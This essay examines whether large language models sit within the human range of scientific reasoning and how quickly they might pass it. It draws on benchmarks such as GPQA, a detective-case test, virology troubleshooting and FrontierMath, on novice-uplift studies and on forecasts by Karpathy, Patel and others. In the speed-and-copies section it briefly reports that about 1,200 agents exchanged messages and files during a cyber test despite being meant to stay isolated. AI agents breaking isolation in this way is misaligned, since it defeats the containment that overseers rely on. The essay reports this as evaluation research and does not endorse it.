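# Are large language models within the human range of scientific reasoning, and how fast could they cross it?

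## What does it mean to be within the human range of scientific reasoning?

Large language models are AI systems that engineers train on huge collections of text, so that the systems can answer questions, write programs and work through problems in words. By 2026 the leading models outscore experts on many science tests with set answers and have contributed to new mathematics. On open-ended research, where nobody supplies the method or the right answer in advance, the evidence is mixed. Forecasters disagree about how long such systems will take to get from the level of a limited human researcher to beyond the best scientists. One line of reasoning gives a short answer, a few years, and it runs as follows:

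1. A single scale of ability can hold both models and people.
2. At scientific reasoning, current models lie on that scale between the weakest and the strongest people.
3. Models gain a roughly constant amount on the scale each year.
4. The human range, meaning the span from the weakest to the strongest people in a stated group, is only a few such yearly gains wide.
5. So models will cross the human range in a few years.

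### Earlier versions of the argument

Before today's large language models, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, explained that if this were so, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might match an average person one day and Einstein the next. Alexander had once found this convincing, but the slow progress of chess programs changed his mind. He came to suspect that the human range is very wide, in which case the same steady progress would take a long time to cross it in areas such as "scientific planning".

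In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei answered, "It depends on the thresholds." He thought two or three years might be enough for AI to seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes his answer.

In the essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that OpenAI's models had advanced from roughly the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to roughly that of a smart high-schooler with GPT-4 in four years, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes the next level in his argument as a model that outperforms people with doctorates. A critic in Lawfare called the high-schooler comparison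 a leap of faith that the whole extrapolation depends on. The criticism has some merit. GPT-4 did beat most high-schoolers on standardised exams, but the extrapolation also depends on the comparison holding for the many other things a high-schooler can do.

### Which steps are facts and which are definitions

The common scale (premise 1) is mostly a choice. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concedes that there is no good general measure of performance across different kinds of mind, so a forecaster has to pick some tasks and decide how much each one counts. Nobody can refute such a choice, though it can turn out to be a bad one. *A Bear Case*, an online essay sceptical of fast progress, points to pairs of very similar tasks where any person who can do one can do the other, but a language model can do only one. An examiner can guess a good deal about a person's other abilities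 from an exam result, but much less about a model's if it has gaps of this kind.

How a forecaster weights different tasks can also settle premise 2 before anyone measures anything. *Superintelligence is already here, today* counts current AI as superintelligent because it can do mental work that no human can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extracting many of its basic conclusions. Someone else could accept all of this and still place the same models below a competent graduate student by giving more weight to other tasks.

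Once a forecaster has fixed the tasks, the people, the test conditions and the unit, the remaining questions are empirical: where models now fall, how much they gain in a year, and how wide the human range is. The forecaster can then calculate how long models will take to cross the range, assuming they keep gaining at the same rate all the way to the top. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* questions that assumption. If language models have a built-in limit on general reasoning that neither more computation nor added tools can remove, a straight line through past results is a poor guide to later ones.

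### What scientific reasoning includes

Scientific reasoning is the thinking involved in science, as opposed to the physical work. If some of the wheat on a farm is wilting, a scientist first decides whether the problem is worth studying and what exactly to ask about it. She then forms hypotheses, such as a fungus or waterlogged soil, and designs a test that could distinguish between them, for instance by treating some plots with fungicide and draining others. She interprets the results, then judges how strong the evidence is by considering whether chance could have produced the difference and whether the drained plots also happened to get more sun.

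An exam question usually supplies the problem, and often the hypotheses, and leaves only the interpretation to the model. A model could therefore be strong on exams and still weak at choosing what to study. Experts also disagree about what would count as a scientific discovery by an AI, and better models will not settle that disagreement because it is about a definition. In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists had found ideas from two new models, o3 and o4-mini, to be novel and useful. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) warns that experts may struggle to reach any consensus on whether an AI has made a discovery.

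### Which people?

A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test as the model, under stated conditions. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model scores 60% on a science test where the general public averages 30%, science graduates 50% and specialists 75%. The model is far above the public, somewhat above graduates and clearly below specialists, so a headline could describe it as above or below human level depending on the group chosen.

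Averages alone do not show how unusual a score is, because that depends on how far people within each group differ. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation (SD), a unit of spread. A percentile is the share of a group that a given score beats. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a score one SD above the average is at about the 84th percentile. If the SD in the example is 10 points in every group, the model's position comes out like this:

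| Comparison group | Group average | Model's distance from it | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 30% | 3 SDs above | 99.9th |
| Science graduates | 50% | 1 SD above | 84th |
| Specialists | 75% | 1.5 SDs below | 7th |

A specialist two SDs above the specialists' average would score 95%, which leaves the model 35 points short of the best in the field.

Near the top of a profession, large differences in ability can look small in percentiles. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, gives the example of a profession of 2 million people. The median member ranks 1,000,000th. The rank is about 300,000 at one standard deviation (SD) above the median, 50,000 at two, 2,700 at three and 63 at four, while five SDs is just past the best person in the field. Moving up one SD from the median means overtaking about 700,000 people, but the same gain from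 four SDs above it means overtaking only about 60.

The bottom of the range needs to be defined as carefully as the top. AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks reaches down to zero, since some people are too ill to attempt them. If the range includes all adults, any model that answers one question correctly is above the weakest person, which makes half of premise 2 trivially true. That half is informative only when a forecaster names a low point, such as the median adult or a first-year research student. Performance varies widely even within a narrow group like working researchers. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

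Expert baselines can also overstate the top of the human range. If a test covers ten sciences and the 75% baseline comes from ten specialists, each answering questions in their own field, no single specialist could reach 75% across the whole test. A model that scores below that baseline may still beat every specialist who contributed to it.

The right comparison group depends on what the forecaster wants to know. For a tutoring service, it may be enough to compare the AI with the general public. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argued that the benchmark for a full human-level AI should be peak human performance and beyond, rather than the typical person. He also thought AI could speed up research well before that point, because many cheap calls to a weaker system could partly make up for its faults.

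### Time, tools and attempts

Specialists who score 75% with ten minutes per question might reach 90% with a day per question, which would make the model's 60% look much worse. Similarly, if internet access raised the graduates' average from 50% to 62%, the same model would drop from the 84th percentile of graduates to about the 42nd. This is why descriptions of models as resembling "a limited human with internet access" include the internet. Training has already exposed a model to much of what is online, so comparing it with people working from memory mixes up knowledge with reasoning. Letting the people search removes some of the difference in knowledge.

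The number of attempts can matter more than either. Suppose the model's 60% means a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each try. With five tries, the chance that at least one is right is about 99%, but somebody has to recognise the right answer among the five. If nobody can, a common substitute is a majority vote, which on questions with two possible answers raises the model's score only to about 68%, still below the specialists. A different model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong would have the same score on a single attempt but gain nothing from extra tries.

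Retries matter most on hard problems. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 forum post, observes that even a 1% or 5% chance of success can be worth a lot, given enough attempts or enough equally able researchers. At 5% a try, fifty independent tries succeed at least once about 92% of the time. But the tries may not be independent, since the post grants that avoiding old mistakes is difficult, at least for people. A fair comparison also has to count human retries, because science as a whole has always had many people attempting the same problem.

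### Why equal gains in percentage are not equal steps

Steady yearly gains (premise 3) can only be measured on a scale whose steps are the same size from bottom to top. Percentage scores are not such a scale, because going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a test-taker's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them.

Test designers usually handle this with item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that someone answers a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)), where *a* is the person's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. Solving for a − d gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75 units, nearly four times the 0.20 units between 50% and 55%.

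In the invented example, the public and the graduates are 20 percentage points apart, and so are the average specialist and the one who scores 95%. In log-odds, the lower gap is 0.85 and the upper gap is 1.85. Suppose the model rose from 50% to 60% last year. It would reach 95% in three and a half years if it kept gaining 10 percentage points a year, but in a little over six years if its log-odds kept rising at last year's rate.

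The formula describes single questions, but a real test contains a mixture. The last 5% may be extremely hard problems, for which even the log-odds understate the improvement needed, or questions with a wrong answer key, which no amount of ability will overcome. Scores also depend on how the questions were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the frontier of many fields, tried every question on leading AI models and excluded those that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This guaranteed low early scores, which therefore reveal little about how models compared with people.

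Some forecasters therefore measure what goes into the models instead of test scores. They use effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company triples its computation and also finds a method that needs only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises ninefold, which is almost one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). In Aschenbrenner's trend, computation and algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute rose roughly tenfold each year, before counting improvements in how people use the models.

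Estimating how fast models' ability will rise as effective compute grows requires knowing how many standard deviations (SDs) of ability each order of magnitude adds, and the published estimates are rough. Greenblatt compared successive models on exams and contests and estimated about 1.2 SDs, "with huge error bars". The 2026 forum post estimates about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs, with a range of 25 to 100 points. If the human range runs from three SDs below average to three above, crossing it takes a little under two orders of magnitude of effective compute on the forum post's central estimate and five on Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's SDs describe the spread within a profession, while the forum post's describe the spread across the whole population, but the gap is still large enough to change the estimate of how many years the crossing would take.

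## What kind of limited human does a current model resemble?

People who compare a language model to a limited human with internet access are usually describing someone who has read almost everything, works very fast at a computer and exists in thousands of copies, rather than an ordinary below-average scientist. But this person can't do physical work in a laboratory, remembers little from one job to the next, needs many examples to learn anything new and makes strange mistakes. Some of these traits fit the models of early 2025 much better than those of late 2026.

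### Wide reading and the internet

No person has read as much as a language model processes in training. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel said the model Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Someone reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 200,000 years to read that much.

Access to what language models have read helps even people who can already search the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The longest task allowed 13 hours. The novices worked either with only the internet, with AI summaries in search results switched off, or with the internet and several language models, including o3, Gemini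 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants, mostly from outside the sciences, answered written questions over two months and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 could program and had science or engineering backgrounds, and each typically did one long coding task in a single condition.

The novices answered correctly about 5% of the time with only the internet and over 17% of the time with models, about three and a half times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The 5% is close to the bottom of the scale. Many questions listed 4 to 10 statements and asked for every true one, so a blind guess would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten.

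| Test | Novices with models | Comparison group | Score of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Novices, internet only | 5.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Experts, internet only | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | Novices, internet only | 10.4% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | Experts, internet only | 31.0% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | Models alone (average) | 41.1% |
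| Molecular biology | 25.3% | Experts, internet only | 32.5% |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | Models alone | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology) | 42.2% | Models alone | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone | 21.1% |

I put little weight on the novices' wins over the experts, because the novices had up to an hour and a half per question while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The samples were also small. If one novice in each condition answered each of the 60 virology questions, the standard error on 27.7% is nearly six percentage points, about the same as the novices' lead over the experts.

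Models working alone beat the people using them on most of the tests, even though each model answered from a single prompt. The evidence for an apparent exception, Humanity's Last Exam, is weak. The novices tried only 18 of its questions, so 27.8% means about five right answers, and a few participants found some of the questions online in full. Part of the novices' difficulty was recognising a good answer. Most of those with models (83%) tried to check the output, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

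The novices in the control condition really were limited humans with internet access. Like the non-experts who had web access when they tried GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions, they gained little from searching, and their scores hardly rose as the hours passed. Models from 2025 scored far above them, and above the experts on the pathogen and molecular biology questions. The usual description of a model as a limited human with internet access therefore understates its ability on questions of this kind, unless that human is also extremely well read.

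### A computer but no hands

Zhang and colleagues tested only digital work, including some with simulated laboratory equipment, and they say it is an open question whether this work would transfer to a physical laboratory. The one randomised trial in a wet laboratory used models from mid-2025. Having no hands deprives a model of knowledge that people gain by doing experiments. A technician who has watched an experiment fail a dozen times, for example, often knows things that the written protocol leaves out. Having no hands does not, however, directly lower a model's place in the human range of scientific reasoning.

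The computer in this comparison now fits models better than it did. In the October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led work on Tesla's Autopilot, said that AI agents could not yet use a computer properly. (An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps.) By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

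### Memory from one job to the next

Ordinary use of a model does not change the network that training produced. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text currently in front of it (its context window) to working memory. He thinks people move some of each day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and that models have no equivalent, so each new session starts from the same point. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a newsletter post from August 2025, says current models do everything "in their first hour on the job."

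Engineers have partly worked around this with longer context windows and software that saves notes and feeds them back later. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people 12 hours. A model could hardly do a task that long without keeping track of what it had already tried. But a programmer who did a hundred such tasks for one company would be much quicker at the last than at the first, and these figures do not measure whether a model would also get quicker.

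Splitting a large project among agents does not obviously solve the problem. Second Thoughts points out that a programmer who finishes one part understands the whole slightly better, and may have found a handy way of testing the code or come to doubt the overall design. If a separate agent does that part and its memory then disappears, this understanding is lost.

### Learning from few examples

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs few examples to reach a given level of skill. Second Thoughts compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still learning to handle motorways and snow. The cars had done at least 10,000 times as much driving. Waymo's cars are not language models, but there is a similar gap in go and chess, where a person improves far more from 1,000 games than a program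 does.

The raw ratio probably overstates the gap. The teenager has already spent sixteen years seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution shaped. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth and so cannot have learned to run from practice.

Still, reinforcement learning is a wasteful way to train models to solve problems. A model might attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times and get the right answer three times. The training then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including any mistakes. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model gets only one grade at the end of a long attempt. Second Thoughts notes that if the task were a month-long project, the model would get roughly one bit of information a month.

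Models may learn much faster from what is in their context window than from training. Patel calculated that Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, but uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in context, about 35 million times as much. However, storing more about a text is not the same as learning more from it. Second Thoughts doubted that models learned new ideas from context, because they struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a couple of examples. That evidence is now out of date, since ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first ARC-AGI set. Examples may still mostly remind models of ideas they had already seen in training, as Second Thoughts also suggested.

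### Can knowledge make up for weaker learning?

One explanation for this profile is that performance depends on both how much someone knows and how well they handle what they do not know. Knowledge here includes methods as well as facts, so a model that has absorbed thousands of worked solutions can often solve a problem that a person would have to work out from scratch. On this view, vast knowledge lets a mediocre learner score as well as a clever person. Second Thoughts suggested that this was happening on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where models of 2025 tended to use an obscure theorem or a long brute-force solution.

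When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from scratch, he replaced a standard component with his own code. The coding models he used kept trying to put the standard one back. He suspects that models are held back by how much they know, and he wants researchers to strip out most of that knowledge and keep the part that solves problems, which he calls the "cognitive core".

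The novice study offers some evidence for the same view. On one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having models disappeared. Novices with models scored 53.4%, and those without scored 58.2%. Perhaps the models had mainly been supplying knowledge that everyone could now get from the paper. But this evidence is thin, because the models did not receive the paper and sometimes refused to help, and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section. On another coding task in the study, novices with models scored 77.8%, and those without scored 16.7%.

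If the explanation is right, models have been moving through the human range by accumulating knowledge, which may be slow, and a future model that also learned well could cross the rest much faster.

The first of two good replies is that intelligence may consist mostly of learned methods for solving problems. People are bad at carrying skills from one field to another, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject, which would be odd if their brilliance came from a general problem-solving ability. Human infants also surpass chimpanzees more in copying others than in general problem solving. If intelligence is mostly learned methods, models have a great deal of it, and there may be no separate core of general ability to extract. I think this explains a lot, but not why people learn so much more from each game of go than AI systems do.

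The other reply is that researchers have not tried very hard to make AI learn from little data. A Go program can play millions of games against itself for almost nothing, so its designers have little reason to care how many it needs. Size may also explain some of the gap, since larger networks tend to need fewer examples. Game-playing networks are very roughly a hundred times smaller than language models, and Second Thoughts puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion connections and the human brain at about 100 trillion. Today's models still learn more slowly than people, but the gap may be due more to priorities and scale than to any lasting limit, so it is risky to assume that it will still be there in ten years.

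### Uneven reliability

In January 2026 Karpathy compared coding agents' mistakes to those of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", as The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports. The agents built on wrong assumptions without checking them, did not ask when something was unclear, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. A junior developer who did this would presumably improve after a few corrections, so the agents' unreliability is partly another result of their poor memory.

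Reliability has improved since 2025, but the task lengths above overstate it. Anthropic describes them as tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own", but they are based on tests by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which usually measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Few people would call a colleague reliable who failed half of their 12-hour assignments. This hardly matters for some work, because running a program often reveals that it has failed, but a wrong interpretation of an experiment can go unnoticed for years.

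### Speed and copies

Speed and number of copies have the clearest support of all the items. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* described an agent that built Karpathy a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he said would have taken a weekend three months earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a July cyber test, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

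A thousand copies of a model are less useful than a thousand different scientists, because the copies have the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots. Their output also needs checking. In October 2026, Karpathy said mathematicians might be poring over 722 AI-written manuscripts for a while, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

### Do the missing abilities put AGI a decade away?

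Karpathy's 2025 interview became the best-known case for taking the weaknesses seriously. He asked whether you would hire an AI agent as an employee or intern. He thought you would not, because agents lacked intelligence, could not use computers well enough and could not keep learning from experience after training (continual learning). He expected solving these problems to take about a decade.

Karpathy listed specific missing abilities, but he based the ten-year estimate on experience and intuition. When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said that he had watched about 15 years of predictions in the field, that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". His forecast was about agents that could work like employees, but the interview's title applied it to AGI.

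Karpathy changed his mind about agents quickly. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and by December agents were writing 80% of it. He said that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. In February he still thought they needed human direction, judgement and taste. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that he joined the company in May to help use its model, Claude, to speed up research on training. By October he was describing work that would once have taken leading experts years and now took weeks, and a small group of professionals who felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He added that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. His employer sells these systems, which is a reason for some caution, but he changed his mind about coding months before he joined.

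In these later statements, he neither gives a new date for AGI nor withdraws the old one. He has revised one part of the evidence for his decade estimate, the claim that agents do not work, but the part about continual learning still stands.

In November 2026, Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* moved his forecast for superintelligence from "at least the better part of a decade" to 2030 or sooner. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. But Patel expects AI to become as good as the best people at AI research within a couple of years, and he expects that research to produce the abilities still missing. If he is right, models could help build successors that learn like people without first learning that way themselves.

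### What the comparison hides

No actual person has this combination of strengths and weaknesses. If a laboratory hired someone who did, she would summarise the literature on its subject, write the analysis software and answer questions that the senior staff could not, all on her first morning. A year later she would still never have touched a pipette, and she would not know which experiments had failed the previous week, or why, unless somebody gave her the notes. Her colleagues would not know whether to call her a junior or a senior scientist. The phrase "limited human" makes her sound junior. It also encourages people to expect that she will improve with experience, as a limited human usually would, although most of the improvement so far has come from replacing models with newer ones.

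## How do models compare with scientists on questions that have set answers?

A question has a set answer when its author already knows what a correct response looks like, as in an exam. GPQA, the graduate-level science test on which web searching hardly helped, best shows how quickly models overtook experts on such questions. Most tests compare models with one group of people or with none, but GPQA has scores for both specialists and skilled non-experts who could search the web. It therefore shows roughly when models passed the non-experts' lower score and the specialists' higher one.

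### GPQA, from non-expert to expert

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with full access to the web. People with a doctorate in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. GPT-4 scored 39%.

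The non-experts are a fair stand-in for the limited human with internet access, so models outscored that person on this test with GPT-4 in March 2023, if not earlier.

Blind guessing scores 25%, so comparing GPT-4's 39% directly with the specialists' 65% understates the gap between them. If test-takers guess whenever they do not know the answer, a score of *s* per cent means that they answered about (*s* − 25)/75 of the questions without guessing. By that rough correction, the non-experts answered 12% of the questions without guessing, GPT-4 19% and the specialists 53%.

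Nearly all later scores come from a subset called GPQA Diamond, which people often confuse with the full set. Diamond has 198 questions. According to Vals AI, which also tests models on it, the expert validators answered these questions correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. Selecting questions this way pushes the expert score towards 100% and holds the non-expert score to 33% or less, so the human scores from the full set don't apply to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, still shows the full set's 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside its Diamond scores.

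OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting new experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a Nature passage reprinted by Human Progress. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024) reports that o1 was the first model to beat them, with 77.3%. The early version released to users that day, o1-preview, scored 73.3%. The standard error on 198 questions is about three points, so chance could explain o1-preview's lead but probably not o1's.

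o1's scores also varied widely by subject. It got 92.8% of the physics questions right, 69.2% of the biology and 64.7% of the chemistry. Without expert scores for each subject, we can't tell whether it beat the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that such a person should be able to solve.

Two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis, or about seven wrong answers out of 198.

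### How long did the crossing take?

The answer depends on the start date and what counts as the top. GPT-4 came out eight months before GPQA, so counting from the test's publication leaves out those months, when nobody had measured the model this way. Both columns below start from GPT-4's 39%.

| Level reached on Diamond | Model and date | From GPT-4's release (March 2023) | From GPQA's publication (November 2023) |
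|---|---|---|---|
| Average recruited expert (just under 70%) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 18 months | 10 months |
| 92% | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 33 months | 25 months |
| 96% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 42 months | 34 months |

Release dates are a better guide for a forecast because they track the models' progress rather than when someone published a test. Measured by release dates, models took a year and a half to go from slightly above a skilled non-expert to slightly above an average expert. The full climb from non-expert to expert level took at least that long, since GPT-4 was already above the non-experts at the start of that period.

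Passing the average expert also doesn't cross the whole human range, because the best experts score higher. The lower rows show how much longer the full crossing could take. If the best specialists would score 90% on Diamond, models had passed them by December 2025, and the crossing took up to 33 months instead of 18.

Progress over those 18 months was uneven. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 50.6% when OpenAI tested it. Models had gained about 12 points in the 14 months since GPT-4, and they gained another 23 to 27 points in the next four months. The faster gain came from a new kind of training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy rose with more of that training and with more time to work on each problem. Someone extrapolating in a straight line from GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 would have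 expected models to reach the experts' level in about two more years.

### Detective cases that are not online

A very different test shows a similar jump. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a tabletop detective game in which players read a case and then visit locations to collect clues. The publisher sells the cases only on paper, so they are unlikely to have entered any model's training data. The test has 11 cases and 37 questions with free-text answers.

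Players answer every question after the introduction and again after each location. Each answer earns from 0 points, for nothing correct, to 3, for a complete answer. The overall score is the average of the score at the end of the case and the mean score over all its stages, so a player does best by solving the case fully and early. GPT-4.1 marked the answers and agreed with a human marker 87.4% of the time, while two human markers agreed with each other 88.6% of the time.

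The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. Leelawat and Griffin turned scores into percentiles by assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution with the same average and spread as these five students' scores.

| Player or model | Release | Overall score | Estimated human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest student | | 0.89 | 4th |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.10 | 15th |
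| Average student | | 1.43 | 50th |
| GPT-4.1 | Spring 2025 | 1.45 | 53rd |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1.66 | 77th |
| Best student | | 1.80 | 88th |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.04 | 97th |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.10 | 98th |

GPT-4.1 scored about average and GPT-5 near the top mainly because they are different kinds of model. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, while GPT-4.1 starts writing its answer at once. Asking GPT-4.1 to discuss the case before answering raised its score to 1.60, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 was ahead of the average student from the first round, when players had read only the introduction. In that round it did especially well on questions that required generalising from little evidence, where it made bold guesses from several slight clues that people tended to miss.

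Leelawat and Griffin describe a rise from the bottom quarter of human players to the top 5% over nine months of 2025, and attribute about half of it to the arrival of reasoning models. Those dates don't fit neatly with their table, where o1 was already at the 77th percentile in September 2024, and where o3 and GPT-4.1 are far apart despite coming out within weeks of each other. The pace is clearer from the 11 months between GPT-4o, which beat only the weakest of five students, and o3, which beat all five.

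The sample was only five students, and none of them scored anywhere near 2.10, so the "top 5%" is an extrapolation beyond the best person measured. GPT-5 did better than these students, with a 95% confidence interval from the 86th percentile to the 100th. The interval for GPT-4.1 runs from the bottom of the range to the 91st percentile, so its rank is very uncertain.

### Twice as good as virologists?

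A May 2025 preprint reports tests of 27 models on eight sets of biology questions. The top score on the text questions of a virology troubleshooting test more than quadrupled over three years, and o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. The best models also beat experts on the biology part of GPQA and on questions about planning DNA cloning, all without tools.

Experts scored only about 22% on virology troubleshooting, so a model that scores twice as high still gets more than half of the questions wrong. The marking also makes the difference in knowledge look larger than it is, because someone who misjudges one statement in a list gets no credit for the question. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one independently. A person who judges 74% of statements correctly gets the whole question right 22% of the time, and a person who judges 85% correctly gets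 it right 44% of the time.

The experts probably still scored lower than the models. But a ratio of two low scores is weak evidence of how far a model has moved through the human range, and the preprint's results on three older biology tests are even weaker evidence, because the top scores on those tests had already levelled off.

### Harder tests with no people in them

When models score near the top of a test, researchers write harder questions, and the new tests often have no human scores. On FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, for example, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems when the level launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

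The two figures come from different sets. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of announcements from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking much the same. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the sound problems. So models did go from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them in 14 months. We don't know how many of those months they spent within the range of human mathematicians, because these scores compare models only with other models.

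Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are harder still to compare with those of scientists, because the questions run from mathematics to the humanities and even a brilliant specialist would probably do very poorly. Leelawat and Griffin note that the leading model had reached about 38% by December 2025.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad offers a better comparison with people than most benchmarks do, although its human contestants were school students. The official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and OpenAI reported a gold-medal performance.

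### Could the models have seen the answers?

GPQA has been public since November 2023, and a model trained on its questions and answers might recall them without any reasoning. GPT-4 came out before GPQA, so leaked questions could have helped o1 and its successors but not GPT-4. If they did, models crossed the human range more slowly than it appears.

*The Metanym Game* (2026) offers a partial check on whether models memorised GPQA Diamond. It compares twelve models' scores on that test with their scores on freshly generated items, which no model could have memorised. The correlation is 0.98. It would be weaker if some models had simply memorised GPQA, because they should then have done much better on it than on the new items.

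But a correlation only shows that the models rank in roughly the same order on both tests. A leak that added ten points to every model's score would not change the correlation. A leak that helped newer and larger models most might not change it either, since those models are also the more capable ones. *The Metanym Game* concedes that its audit cannot rule out this second kind of leak.

The stronger evidence comes from questions that were probably not in the models' training data. o3 and GPT-5 beat all the students on the paper detective cases, and GPT-5.2 scored 77% on newly written problems at the level of the international science olympiads. Leaked questions may have shifted the date of the GPQA crossing by some months, but they do not explain the models' strong results on new questions.

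### Faulty answer keys

Some apparent mistakes by models are really faults in the test or its marking. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade physics benchmarks and sort the apparent errors into three kinds. The model may be wrong. The marking program may reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 1/√2 where the key has √2/2. Or the question may be defective, for instance because it leaves out an assumption the answer depends on. After the re-grading, the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturated.

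*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many answer keys to mathematics questions about constant percentage growth or decline are wrong because they are calculated as if the change were linear. For example, a car that loses 10% of its value each year is worth 81% of its original price after two years, but a key with this error would give 80%, and the correct answer would be marked wrong.

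In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 check 612 answer keys, most of them for questions that the leading models disagreed on or that every model missed. A second reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude had rejected, and failed in 125 cases. On 94 of the questions that no model had solved, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the key failed the review in 59 of those. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and hardly changed their order.

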